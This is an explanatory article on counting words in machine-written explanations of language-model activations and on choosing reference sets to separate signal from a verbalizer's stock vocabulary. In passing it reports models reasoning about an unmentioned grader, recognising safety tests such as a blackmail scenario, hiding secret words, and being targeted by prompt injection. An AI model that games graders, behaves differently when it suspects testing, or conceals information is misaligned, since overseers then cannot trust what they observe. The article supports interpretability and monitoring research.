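# Keyword summaries of sampled language-model explanations: telling signal from background word frequency

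## What a keyword summary of sampled explanations is

A keyword summary of sampled explanations is a list of the words that appear most often when a language model explains the same thing many times. That thing may be a neuron in another model, a habit in that model's behaviour, or one of its internal states. Analysts make these lists because reading dozens of explanations is tedious and reading thousands is impractical. But a model that has learned to write explanations in one format repeats certain words in nearly all of them, so the list mixes words that are frequent because of the thing explained with words that would be frequent whatever the model was explaining.

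### Activations and verbalizers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. An *activation* is the list that one layer computes at one token position. The model's next word depends on these lists, so they must carry information about what it has read and what it is about to write, but nobody can read that information directly from the raw numbers. There is now more reason to try to interpret them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says his research group at the AI company Anthropic changed its priorities partly because recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a human overseer to check.

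A *verbalizer* is a language model that takes an activation as input and writes a short text about it, called an *explanation*. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token. The researcher's software either replaces the numbers that normally represent this token with the activation or adds the activation to them. The verbalizer then writes as it would after any other prompt.

Verbalizers differ mainly in how much training they get. Patchscopes uses no additional training and has the original model describe its own activation. An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained on questions with known answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples, after which users can ask it any question, such as what secret word a model is hiding.

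A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is trained without questions or reference answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer together with a second model, the reconstructor, which sees only the explanation and has to rebuild the activation from it. An explanation counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic describes this as a round trip from activation to text and back in its account for lay readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that researchers commonly use NLAs to examine models before release, and that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 they found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt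 nor its own output mentioned.

### How an NLA learns to write

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. A fresh copy writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it was never trained on such input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut text snippets off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and prompt another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the four or five features that matter most for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. The style of those lists persists after the warm start, which is one reason a verbalizer has format words, meaning words it uses in almost every explanation.

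Joint training comes next. For an activation $h$, the verbalizer $AV$ samples an explanation $z$, the reconstructor $AR$ turns $z$ into a vector, and training tries to shrink the average squared distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h-AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with the negative of that distance as its reward. For openly available models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the GRPO algorithm, which samples a group of explanations for each activation and makes those that earn higher rewards than the rest of their group more likely. Bazzani and Mossing use groups of eight in their baseline.

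The formula doesn't require $z$ to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores went up. A Kullback–Leibler penalty, which penalizes moving too far from the warm start's word probabilities, helps keep the output in plain English.

Researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

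Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A system that always returned $\bar h$ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. In the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the warm start alone typically gives a score between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why two explanations of one activation differ

A verbalizer can give different explanations of the same activation because it generates text by sampling. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, then picks one at random according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use, tokens are drawn with the probabilities the model computed. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one, so repeated runs give nearly the same text. Early tokens also affect everything after them, so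 an explanation that happens to open on historical chronicles will probably go on about history. GRPO needs this variety because it learns from differences in reward within a group, and eight identical explanations would provide no such differences.

A case study in the original NLA paper illustrates this variety. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and took the activation at the end of the line. The explanation repeatedly mentions "rabbit", which the model did go on to use as its rhyme. It also quotes a line about wearing a white jacket, which isn't in the prompt. Further samples would probably mention the rabbit again but not the jacket, and this expectation is the main reason for counting words.

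Repeated sampling from one activation filters out only some of the uninformative words. Let $p(w\mid h)$ be the probability that an explanation of activation $h$ contains the word $w$. Drawing more samples from $h$ improves the estimate of $p(w\mid h)$, which is low for a stray detail like the jacket, so that detail ranks low in the summary. But a stock word has a high probability for every activation, so it ranks high along with "rabbit" however many samples are drawn from $h$. Telling the two apart requires $p(w\mid h')$ for other activations $h'$.

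### From explanations to a ranked list

The analyst first chooses which activations to explain, and this choice affects the result considerably. An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so a transcript of ten thousand tokens could yield five million tokens of explanation, and in practice people explain only a selection. A random selection can miss the passages that matter. In a safety test that gave Opus 4.6 the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 random tokens from each response of several thousand tokens. The explanations showed fewer signs that the model recognised a test than its own written output did, apparently because the passages where it wrote about its suspicion were so short. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose positions,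 using 4.7 million explanations on concealment and on prompt injection (hiding hostile instructions in text that a model will read). When they ranked positions using only the structure of the chat, explaining the top 5% found the threat nearly as often as explaining every position on three of four datasets.

The next step is to sample several explanations for each object. In the closest published procedure to this one, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) sampled four per object at temperature 0.7. They studied models given extra training to play Taboo, a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but must never state it. For each of these models, they subtracted the original model's activation from the retrained model's and had an NLA describe the difference.

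The next step is to count words. A word's frequency can be measured in at least three ways, which can give different results: how many times the word occurs, how many explanations contain it, and how many objects have at least one explanation containing it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues report the share of explanations and the share of objects. The share of objects is higher because a word has to appear in only one of an object's four explanations for the object to count.

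Finally, the analyst sorts the words and reports the top of the list. Most published counts start from words the researchers already had in mind. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or Arabic. They searched the explanations for names of languages and found references to the language of the eventual answer long before the answer began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. A keyword summary has no preset list, so any word in the vocabulary can rank at the top. This makes it useful for finding what nobody thought to look for, but the top words can also reflect the verbalizer's habits of phrasing.

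Many researchers have another language model summarize the explanations, but this can fail badly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, the blogger jaisood tested such a judge by planting a word in every explanation from one group and in none from the other. The judge could have scored perfectly by detecting this word, but missed it. A word count would almost certainly have found it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues met a different failure when they looked for the effects of harmful fine-tuning. Their NLA's explanations typically opened with a label for genre and format, such as a "blog-style article tone", and the judge wrongly reported these recurring labels as the main finding. A raw word count wouldn't prevent this error, because it would rank the same labels first.

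### Three claims that a summary may make

If "secret" comes near the top of a keyword list, a reader may take this to mean that the verbalizer used the word more than it usually does, that something about these particular objects made it do so, or that the objects really involve a secret. These claims are about frequency, origin and truth, respectively, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The frequency claim requires comparing two bodies of text. The *target set* is the explanations that the analyst wants to summarise, and the *reference set* is other explanations or texts whose word frequencies serve as the baseline. Without a baseline, the analyst can't tell a high count from a normal one. Blasi Núñez and colleagues, for example, checked how often the explanations for each Taboo model contained the secret words of all the other Taboo models. Most secret words were much more common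 in the explanations for their own model. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song". The NLA produced both words for every model, so their appearance in the explanations for their own models is weak evidence that it found those secrets.

A word can pass that test because of something other than the object. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on explanations of 20,000 random tokens from chats and 20,000 from other documents, all produced by the NLA for Google's Gemma 3 12B model. The word "Structured" began 80% of the explanations of chats and 7% of the explanations of other documents. Anyone who used explanations of a single suspicious chat as the target set and explanations of web pages as the reference set would correctly find that "structured" was heavily over-represented. But that would be because the text was a chat, and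 any harmless chat would have produced the excess too.

The origin claim therefore requires a reference set that resembles the target set in everything except the property of interest, and a count of how many objects contribute to the excess. Changing the objects themselves is better still, where possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, then looked for explanations that referred to a test. These became rarer or stayed equally common on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise. This links the wording to the prompts more directly than comparing two sets of transcripts would.

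Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this does not also show that the model believed it was being tested. An activation that encoded only the prompt's artificial look or benchmark formatting would respond to the same edits in the same way. Their broader argument is that the training objective does not guarantee a correct description. Successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, but the text can still describe that activation wrongly.

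*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares two NLAs trained on the model Qwen2.5-7B. One was trained normally, and the other had a warm start on statements that Claude had deliberately made false. The normal NLA reached a reconstruction score (fraction of variance explained, or FVE) of 0.70 and the other reached 0.68, although 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were still implausible when training ended. Qwen2.5-7B is a small and rather old model, and stronger verbalizers are more accurate, but the result suggests that a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the explanations are true.

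So the truth claim needs evidence from outside the explanations, and the right evidence depends on what the word is supposed to describe. If it describes the text the model was reading, the analyst can check that text. In one case from the original NLA paper, the text was about Korean historical records, and one explanation included the claim that it referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The theme was right, but the citation was confabulated, since the text did not include that source. If a keyword list showed only "Joseon", a reader could not tell the correct theme from the false citation.

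Claims about the model itself are harder to check. Bazzani and Mossing marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question as correct, then tested whether this hint had caused the model's wrong answer by removing it and checking whether the answer changed. Reading the prompt could not have settled this, because the hint was there either way. Anthropic raises a further complication about activation oracles. A model may represent several facts about a user without inferring from them that the user is Irish, and the oracle may make that inference itself. The oracle's answer would then misdescribe the activation even though the user is Irish.

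A word can be accurate even if it appears no more often than it does in explanations of other activations. "Structure" may well describe an activation from a highly structured document, but if the verbalizer uses that word for every activation, its appearance is not evidence that it fits this one.

### An example with invented counts

The numbers below are invented. Imagine that an auditor takes 20 activations from transcripts of interest and samples 10 explanations of each, every one exactly 100 words long. The target set then has 200 explanations and 20,000 words. For the reference set the auditor takes 100 other activations and treats them the same way, which gives 1,000 explanations and 100,000 words. Three of the words in the two sets have these counts:

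| Invented counts | "structure" | "secret" | "Joseon" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Occurrences in the target set (20,000 words) | 180 | 60 | 40 |
| Occurrences in the reference set (100,000 words) | 880 | 60 | 4 |
| Target explanations with the word (of 200) | 120 | 48 | 9 |
| Reference explanations with the word (of 1,000) | 590 | 50 | 1 |
| Target activations with the word (of 20) | 20 | 16 | 1 |
| Reference activations with the word (of 100) | 100 | 8 | 1 |

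A list sorted by raw frequency uses only the top row and puts "structure" first, with three times as many occurrences as "secret". But "structure" appears in 60% of the target explanations and 59% of the reference explanations, so it would have topped the list for almost any 20 activations.

"Secret" occurs 60 times in each set, but the reference set is five times as large, so the word is five times as frequent in the target set. There it appears in explanations of 16 of the 20 activations, so one odd transcript cannot account for its frequency.

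"Joseon" is harder to interpret. It occurs 40 times, not far behind "secret", and is almost absent from the reference set, so it may get a very high keyness score, which measures how much more typical a word is of one set than of the other. But all 40 occurrences come from nine explanations of a single activation. The word seems promising as a description of that activation, but it would mislead as a description of all 20 because it never appears in explanations of the other 19. The auditor would still have to read the transcript to find out whether it has anything to do with Korea.

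## Where background words come from

In the invented example, "structure" appears in about 59% of the explanations of unrelated activations. Real verbalizers have such background words too, and what an analyst can do about one depends on where it came from. Rewording the prompt may remove a word the prompt introduced, but probably not one the verbalizer picked up in training.

### Habits of language models

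Language models overuse certain words in much of what they write. Some of the best measurements come from scientific abstracts, because millions of them exist from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues measured the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word, using 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed dated 2010 to 2024 (*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, 2025). Word frequencies change over time anyway, so a rise after 2022 proves little by itself. The researchers therefore needed to estimate how common each word would have been in 2024 if nobody had used a language model.

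Their answer was to extend a straight line through the last two years before ChatGPT could have had much effect. If $p_{2021}$ and $p_{2022}$ are the shares of abstracts containing a word in those years, the expected share in 2024 is

$$q_{2024} = p_{2022} + 2\,\max(p_{2022}-p_{2021},\;0)$$

They left out 2023 because language models might already have affected it. The maximum lets the line rise but never fall, so a word in decline keeps its 2022 share. This makes the method conservative, because a falling line would produce a larger excess. As an invented example, suppose a word appears in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022. Its expected share in 2024 is 1.6%. If it actually appears in 4.0%, the excess is 2.4 percentage points, and the word is 2.5 times as common as expected.

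Kobak and colleagues used both the difference and the ratio between each word's observed and expected frequency, because common words tend to have larger differences and rare words larger ratios. In 2024, "delves" was 28 times as common as expected, and "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. They counted 454 excess words that year, against 190 in 2021, when the pandemic was changing what biomedical researchers wrote about. The excess words from the pandemic were almost all about subject matter, like "remdesivir", whereas those from 2024 were almost all style words, 66% of which were verbs.

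They also had to clean the abstracts first. Many contained strings such as copyright notices or "How to cite this article", and a journal that started adding one would have created excess words unrelated to anyone's writing style. The cleaning changed 286,744 abstracts. Explanations also contain boilerplate, but it is harder to remove because the verbalizer mixes it into its sentences.

The expected frequency does the same job here as a reference set, and it gets less reliable the further the line extends. In a follow-up on the full text of 1.2 million papers, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, fitted the line to five years, 2018 to 2022. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%. They point out that the difference of 17 points understates how many abstracts a language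 model had touched. Let $\beta$ be that share, $p$ the observed frequency, $q$ the expected one, and $m$ the word's frequency in texts that a model helped to write. Then

$$p=(1-\beta)\,q+\beta m \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta=\frac{p-q}{m-q}\;\ge\;\frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

The last step holds because $m$ can't exceed 1. For "these", the lower bound is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. The same arithmetic works for explanations. If a word's background rate is 33% and it appears in half of the target explanations, something must have raised its rate in at least a quarter of them, provided the rest stayed at the background rate.

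Holzwarth and colleagues combine many such words to estimate that 89% of the papers from December 2025 show signs of help from a language model. They admit that this method becomes less reliable over time, since people may copy the models' vocabulary or deliberately avoid it. Their estimate also means that recent scientific prose is a poor sample of purely human writing. Other researchers have applied the approach to languages other than English, for example in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026).

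A rise in a word's frequency doesn't show that a language model caused it, so Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, also compared human and machine texts directly. They listed 50 words that had become much more common in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, which excluded words like "omicron". Then they took 10,000 abstracts from 2020, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize each one, and had it write a new abstract from the summary, so that the human and machine texts covered the same subjects. Only 21 of the 50 words were also significantly more common in the machine versions. "Mash" had become ten times as common in PubMed, but ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it.

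It is less clear why models use these words so often. Juzek and Ward found the 21 words far less often in news, Wikipedia and other likely training text than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model was probably not just reproducing the frequencies in its training text. They also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with only basic training and one trained further as a chatbot, partly on human ratings. The basic version was about equally uncertain on human and ChatGPT-written abstracts (1.616 and 1.633 on their measure), while the chatbot version was less uncertain on ChatGPT's (0.886 against 1.051). That points to the later training, although some other feature of ChatGPT's prose could have caused the difference. A direct test with human raters was inconclusive. Participants preferred abstracts without these words when "delve" would have appeared in the first sentence, perhaps because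 they already associated it with AI.

Different models also have different habits. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected answers to the same prompts from five leading chatbots of 2024 and trained a classifier to tell which chatbot had written each one. It was right 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Several of their further tests bear on keyword summaries:

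- Shuffling the words of each answer barely reduced accuracy, so much of the difference lies in which words a model uses, and a word count will pick that up.
- Asking for plain text without lists or bold type reduced accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%, in a test with four smaller models.
- Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the answers. Paraphrasing explanations before counting is therefore unlikely to remove a verbalizer's habits.
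- A classifier could hardly tell which of five temperatures had produced an answer (37.9%, against 20% for guessing), so changing the temperature probably won't remove them either.

None of these studies looked at explanations of activations, and an NLA may never write "delve". Still, they give a reason to expect habits in any verbalizer, and to measure them for the one in use. Verbalizers are trained on another model's text, and Sun and colleagues warn that a model trained this way can inherit the other model's habits.

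### Training examples and prompts

Much of the vocabulary that an NLA's verbalizer learns from Claude's warm-start summaries comes from the instruction Claude was given for writing them. In that instruction, which they print in full, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ask Claude to list four or five features and suggest ten types, including syntax, register, genre, narrative momentum, repetition and how certain the writer sounds. Most of these types concern the form of a text more than its subject. The instruction also encourages hedges such as "often" and "typically", and requires the last feature to describe the very end of the snippet.

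Each type comes with a sample phrase, and Claude's summaries stay close to these. The snippet in the researchers' example describes political arrests in sixteenth-century Korea and breaks off in the middle of the word "Joseon". Here is some of the instruction's wording next to Claude's:

| Wording in the instruction | Wording in Claude's summary |
|---|---|
| "unclosed parenthesis from line 3 requires matching closing parenthesis" | "requires completion of the dynasty name" |
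| "formal academic tone maintained throughout using passive voice" | "Formal historical chronicle style maintained through passive constructions" |
| "patterns established earlier" | "following the established pattern" |
| "immediate constraints" | "creates immediate syntactic requirement" |

The words "maintained", "established" and "immediate" have no particular connection to Korea. A verbalizer that learns from hundreds of thousands of such summaries will learn these words along with the facts. The effect persists in the researchers' explanation of the carrot couplet, which mentions the rabbit but also contains "structure", "pattern", "format" and "final token", terms that would fit unrelated texts equally well.

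Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instruction "deliberately leads the witness". They wanted the summaries to resemble descriptions of a model's internal processing because the verbalizer would later have to produce such descriptions, and they accept that this introduces unknown biases. To limit these biases, they used mostly ordinary documents and few chats for the warm start. They reasoned that Claude would be less likely to speculate about an assistant's motives when the text contained no assistant, but they didn't study whether this worked.

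The verbalizer also gets its own prompt each time it runs. The Claude version describes the verbalizer as a meticulous AI researcher who must describe the vector in four or five snippets of text, while the version for openly available models specifies two or three. Because the prompt is the same for every activation, any words it encourages become background words.

Activation oracles answer a different question each time, and words from the question can end up in the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the questions moved test scores by about 10% in either direction. One of their questions was why the assistant had given an answer, and another was whether it had done so "out of ethical concern". An analyst who used the second question should expect "ethical" near the top of the keyword list, whatever the activation contained. A reference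 set made with the first question wouldn't show that the word came from the question.

### The starting point of training

Joint training rewards a verbalizer only for helping the reconstructor, so one might expect it to remove useless words. The researchers who gave a Qwen2.5-7B NLA a warm start on false statements also tried two gentler changes, and the useless words disappeared in both cases. In the first, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." to every one of Claude's summaries. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with this sentence, but fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about 12% of the run, removed it completely.

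They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, which should have been harder to remove. Carthage still appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. They attributed this drop to the 150-token limit on explanations, since a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without giving the reconstructor any information.

Some format words probably survive because they are useful. Knowing whether a text is a recipe or a dialogue helps a lot in predicting its activations, so genre labels help the reconstructor even though they clutter a keyword list. The phrase "final token" introduces the part of the explanation that matters most for reconstruction. When the researchers trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each of Claude's summaries, which describes how the snippet ends, it reached a reconstruction score of 0.67,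 compared with 0.70 for the full summaries. The phrase takes up only two or three tokens at the start of that paragraph, so there is little pressure to remove it.

The experiment with false statements shows that falsehoods from the warm start can also survive reinforcement learning. For each snippet, Claude had to find the important features and then write something related to them but entirely false. After this warm start, the reconstructor scored 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the normal version. Reinforcement learning then almost closed the gap without making the claims much more plausible. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 check the explanations of 1,000 new texts claim by claim. The share of plausible claims rose only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the NLA with the false start, and fell from 21% to 7.6% in the normal one.

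The comparison suggests that a verbalizer's starting point can shape its wording long after the warm start, at least in an NLA this small. One test text described exercises to do after using a squat machine. Both NLAs wrote about exercise, the upper and lower body, and the cut-off word "exer" at the end, but the one with the false start also claimed that the text described a book. "Exercise" would rank high in a keyword summary from either NLA, and "book" might also rank high in the summary from the NLA with the false start, for reasons unrelated to the text.

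Further training can create new background words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training an NLA on the Taboo models and gave it a bonus whenever an explanation contained the model's secret word. At one setting of the bonus, words such as "hint" and "secret" spread until nearly every explanation at almost every token position contained some of them. The words were accurate, since these models did have secrets, but they had become too common to show at which positions the NLA was detecting the concealment. A different setting avoided this and stopped the NLA from mentioning "leaf" for every model in the test group, but it began to mention "snow" for several models with other secrets, in up to 12.6% of cases. Background rates measured on one version of a verbalizer therefore may not hold for the next.

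### Format labels in a model comparison

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used a language-model agent as the judge. It investigated three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on risky financial advice, one on bad medical advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. The NLA described how each version's activations differed from the original model's on 20 harmless prompts, and the agent had to work out from these descriptions what the training had changed. It mistook genre and format labels for the main finding.

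Conclusions reached with the NLA earned an average grade of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for activation oracles and 3.55 for a method that combines several simpler ways of reading activation differences. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The NLA fell furthest behind the others on financial advice, where it scored 2.93 and the oracle scored 4.73, but it beat the oracle on medical advice.

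The labels may partly explain the low grades, though the team does not report a count of them. They appeared in nearly all the explanations, while the subject of the harmful training appeared in only some. Even when an explanation named the subject, it could be hard to pick out among words about format, as in "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure".

The labels survived the subtraction of the original model's activation because they come from the verbalizer itself. Subtraction should remove whatever the two models have in common, but it changes only the vector that goes into the verbalizer. The verbalizer still writes in its usual format, opening with a genre and a tone, whatever vector it receives.

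### Why a stop-word list does not remove these words

Analysts usually clean up a word count by deleting stop words, a fixed list of very common words such as "the", "of" and "these" that would otherwise fill the top of every ranking. The list doesn't include "tone", "article", "structure" or "format", because these are ordinary content words that are common in this verbalizer's explanations but not especially common in English as a whole.

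Filtering by part of speech doesn't help much either. An NLA's format words are largely nouns, so keeping only nouns would keep "structure" and might remove a revealing verb like "conceal". The filter would have worked fairly well on the PubMed abstracts, where 79% of the excess content words were nouns and most of the style words were verbs or adjectives.

The analyst could add the verbalizer's format words to the stop list by hand. This works for a phrase like "final token", which hardly ever matters. But many other words have a second meaning. "Structure" may describe a protein, "article" a clause in a treaty and "token" a cryptocurrency. Kobak and colleagues had to sort 900 excess words into content and style by hand, without knowing which year each word came from, and left some unlabelled because they could be either. An analyst who writes a stop list after seeing the target set isn't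 blinded in this way, and may delete an inconvenient result along with the format words.

Deleting background words also hides changes in their frequency. If "structure" normally appears in 59% of explanations and then appears in 95%, the increase is informative, but the summary will omit it.

Sometimes the label for a text's format is itself the finding. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests, they counted "genre is 2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context" as a sign that it did. They did not count "careful evaluation of multiple sources", which came from an explanation in the same test. A stop list treats every use of "evaluation" the same way, so the word would be counted in both phrases or in neither.

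## Choosing what to compare against

A reference set gives a background rate for each word, so a format word such as "structure" stays on the list only if it is more frequent than that rate. But the list then depends on the reference as much as on the target. Explanations of a chat differ from newspaper articles in hundreds of ways, and comparing the two would mix all those differences together. The table lists the usual choices in rough order of how much background they remove.

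| Reference set | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A general English corpus | Common English words | The model's style, format words, type of text, subject |
| Ordinary output of the same model | The model's favourite words as well | Format words, type of text, subject |
| The verbalizer given a random or mean vector | Many format words as well | Words that any real activation brings out, type of text, subject |
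| The verbalizer given other real activations, matched for position and type of text | Most format words, and words for the type of text | Whatever else sets the target apart, usually its subject |
| The same position in an unmodified model | The subject of the text as well | Every effect of the extra training |
| A model given only the input text | Anything a reader could infer from the text | What the activation adds, and differences between the two explainers |

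The right reference depends on the claim. A close match removes words that correctly describe the target if they also describe the reference, so a lower row isn't always better. To claim that a transcript is about secrets, an analyst needs to compare against explanations of other transcripts. If the claim is that fine-tuning taught the model a secret, the analyst needs to compare against the model from before fine-tuning, reading the same transcript.

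### What corpus linguists found

Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, have long compared word frequencies in this way. Pojanapunya and Watson Todd (2021), in *The Influence of the Benchmark Corpus on Keyword Analysis*, kept one target set fixed and changed only the reference. Their target was 400 research articles in applied linguistics, about 2.8 million words in all. They compared it with five reference sets:

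- other articles from applied linguistics
- articles from related fields, such as psychology and education
- articles from science and engineering
- transcripts of spoken academic English
- the British National Corpus, 100 million words of general English

The researchers dropped words that occurred fewer than 200 times or in fewer than 40 of the 400 articles, ranked the rest by log-likelihood, a common keyness score, and took the top 100 from each comparison. Any two lists shared 38 words on average, with a range of 3 to 77. Only three words appeared on all five lists.

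Another set of lists, which included every word in the top 5% of the range of scores, shows why. Comparing the 400 articles with spoken transcripts brought out "of", "the" and "in", which are more typical of writing than of speech. Comparing them with science articles brought out "she", "he" and "they", presumably because engineers write less about people. The comparison with related fields brought out "learners", "vocabulary" and "grammar". The comparison with other applied linguistics articles brought out "chat", "anxiety" and "robinson", but not "language", because both sets of articles were about language. The absence of "language" suits a reader who wants to know how the 400 articles differ from the rest of their field, but not one who wants to know what they are about.

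The closest reference also produced the keywords least widely spread across the target articles. Only 24% of them occurred in at least half of the articles, compared with 94% of the keywords from the spoken transcripts. The same is likely to happen with explanations, because a well-matched reference removes the words that all the objects share. More of the remaining words will then come from a single activation, as "Joseon" did in the invented example. A good match therefore makes it more important to check how many objects a word comes from.

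The size of the reference seems to matter much less than its type. Pojanapunya and Watson Todd summarise earlier experiments. In one, Xiao and McEnery got very similar top ten keywords from references of 100 million and one million words. Scott tried 22 random samples of different sizes from the British National Corpus and also found little difference. But when he used nine genres from the same corpus, the agreement between keyword lists ranged from 20% to 70%.

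Scott deliberately looked for a bad reference, and even when he compared a modern book profile and a doctor-patient conversation with the works of Shakespeare, he judged the keywords reasonable. But reasonable-looking keywords are weak evidence that a reference is good, because almost any English reference will remove "the" and leave words that look meaningful. A verbalizer's format words look meaningful too, so a list headed by "narrative", "tone" and "structure" could pass for a sensible description of many texts.

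These experiments mostly concern words that are frequent in the target, but the size of the reference set matters more for rare words. In the invented example, "Joseon" appeared in one of the 1,000 reference explanations, and it could easily have appeared in none or five of another 1,000. Adding new activations also helps more than adding further explanations of the same ones.

### References without a real activation

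A general English corpus is a poor reference for explanations, but it is useful for finding format words. Words such as "syntactic" and "token" are rare in general English and common in an NLA's explanations, so they will rank near the top whatever the activations contain. Pojanapunya and Watson Todd recommend a general corpus for describing a type of text broadly, but with explanations the result would mostly describe the verbalizer's writing style. A corpus from before late 2022 is safer, since later ones contain a good deal of text that language models helped write.

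Comparing against background word frequency can also remove real signal when the words that carry it are common. Explanations of a model that is about to refuse may quote phrases such as "I cannot say". If the reference text contains a lot of conversation, "I", "cannot" and "say" may all have high background rates, and the evidence of refusal will drop out of the keyword list. Counting the whole phrase instead of its separate words would avoid this.

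Comparing against ordinary output from the verbalizer's own base model filters out words the model uses often in any context, such as "delve". The output should come from that model because other chatbots overuse different words. This comparison doesn't filter out format words, since a chatbot's answer to a cooking question wouldn't normally mention the final token. It can also filter out words that describe the subject of the target activations. If the ordinary output consists of answers about computer security and the target activations come from a hacking transcript, "vulnerability" will look like one of the model's habits.

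Giving the verbalizer a vector that represents no particular text, while keeping the prompt and sampling settings the same, reveals the format words directly. The two obvious candidates are a random vector and the average of many activations, and both have drawbacks.

A random vector is a full-strength input rather than an empty one, because Blasi Núñez and colleagues, like the original NLA team, rescale every vector to a fixed length. Its direction probably never came up in training, but the verbalizer will still write its two or three snippets. Some of the words will be its usual format words and others may be reactions to an unfamiliar input, and a word count doesn't separate them.

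The average activation is closer to what the verbalizer was trained on, but it contains whatever the averaged texts have in common. If those texts are ordinary documents, the explanations may include words about documents. If they are the transcripts under investigation, the average will contain the property the analyst hopes to find, and the comparison will remove that property. The average is also only one vector, no matter how many explanations the analyst samples from it.

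Neither reference reproduces how format words vary between real activations. If a verbalizer mentions "dialogue" for every chat and "paragraph" for every essay, a random vector may produce neither word, and both words will then look like signal.

### Other real activations

Explanations of other real activations solve this problem if the activations come from similar texts. For the Gemma NLA that opened 80% of its explanations of chats with "Structured" but only 7% of the others, a reference set with equal numbers of both would give a background rate of 43.5%. Explanations of chats would then appear to use the word almost twice as often as expected, and explanations of web pages about one-sixth as often. Separate reference sets for chats and other texts would avoid both errors.

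Position also matters. Torrielli and colleagues cite a finding by Bowkis and Africa that explanations at generic positions describe the local text format, so a target set of activations from the ends of messages needs a reference set from the ends of other messages. Activations from before the user's first word can't be compared across prompts, because a chat model reads a fixed series of tokens there. Each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so these activations are identical for every prompt. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues set up an activation oracle for comparison, their software would have read only these opening tokens by default, so they had it read the whole sequence instead.

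The closest match often comes from the same transcript. To test whether prompt injection affects explanations, Torrielli and colleagues compared positions inside the injected instruction with positions elsewhere in the same user message. This kept the type of text, the speaker and the rest of the conversation the same. Another language model classified explanations as being about the attack 13 to 66 times as often inside the injected instruction as outside it, depending on the model under study. In a similar comparison for lying, within a single reply, the ratio was 8 for one model and 9 for the other.

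On a third dataset, the ratio was below one for all four models because of the reference. These transcripts come from a game in which the prompt tells the model to protect an access code while attackers try to extract it. Explanations already counted as being about the threat when the model was just guarding the code, so an attack could not raise the rate much. The judge answered yes at 68% to 86% of all positions. A keyword list would have the same problem with "access", "code" and "protect", which describe these transcripts correctly but would be just as common in the reference.

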